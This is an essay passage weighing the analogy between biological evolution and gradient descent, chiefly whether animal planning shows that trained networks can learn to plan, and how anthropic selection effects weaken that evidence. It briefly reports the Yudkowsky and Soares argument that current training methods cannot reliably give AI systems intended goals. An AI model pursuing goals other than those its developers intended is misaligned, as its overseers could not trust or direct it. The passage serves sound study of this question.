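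Others replied that this standard would rule out most analogies, because two cases rarely have exactly the same causes. They also distinguish between using evolution as evidence for a prediction and using it to notice possibilities worth checking. The argument about planning largely passes Pope's test anyway. It holds that a complex ability becomes reachable when the intermediate steps are useful, and experiments have found that this happens in gradient training too. But those experiments are now better evidence about networks than evolution is.

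In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the evolution analogy to argue that current methods cannot reliably give AI systems the goals we want. A later response, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares developers to dog breeders, because both choose the environment and the traits to reward. This matters for assembly because developers can deliberately provide intermediate tasks, as Lenski's team did by rewarding simpler operations, whereas no one did this for the ancestors of mammals. The essay adds that gradient descent resembles learning within a brain more than it resembles breeding, since it makes targeted changes instead of waiting for mutations, and that no analogy can replace studying gradient descent itself.

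*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so animals cannot have failed to adopt its goals. This objection is a problem for some arguments about what AI systems will want, but not for the argument about planning, which requires only that selection preserved changes that helped animals leave offspring.

### A selection effect

We can infer little about how likely planning was to evolve from the fact that it evolved in our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom make this point about human intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The same reasoning applies to planning if only creatures descended from planners can ask how planning arose.

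How far this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Suppose we start with even odds that planning evolves on every planet with animals or on only one in a hundred. If we reason as if we were a random sample from all observers, the odds stay even, because all observers find planning in their own ancestry under both hypotheses. Another approach also favours hypotheses under which more observers like us exist. If the first hypothesis implies a hundred times as many observers, the odds become 100 to 1 in its favour. Some philosophers object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from little more than our own existence.

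On the more cautious approach, abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent are better evidence, because our existence didn't depend on them. Shulman and Bostrom point to crows, and to octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago. If crows evolved planning independently instead of inheriting it from an ancestor they share with us, then evolving it probably didn't take extraordinary luck, at least for animals that already had brains like those of early land vertebrates. But even independent origins wouldn't show how much luck it took to evolve the features that both lineages inherited. Neurons, for instance, may have been very hard to evolve, and crows, octopuses and humans all inherited them from a common ancestor.

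The effect also weakens the inference from evolution to training. Every step towards planning in our lineage could have been small and useful, and the whole series could still be very rare. Studies of trained networks avoid this problem, because the researchers would exist whether or not a network learned to plan. They can train many networks and count the failures, as Michaud and colleagues did with 40 networks. The published record could still exaggerate how often networks learn to plan if researchers seldom report failed runs.
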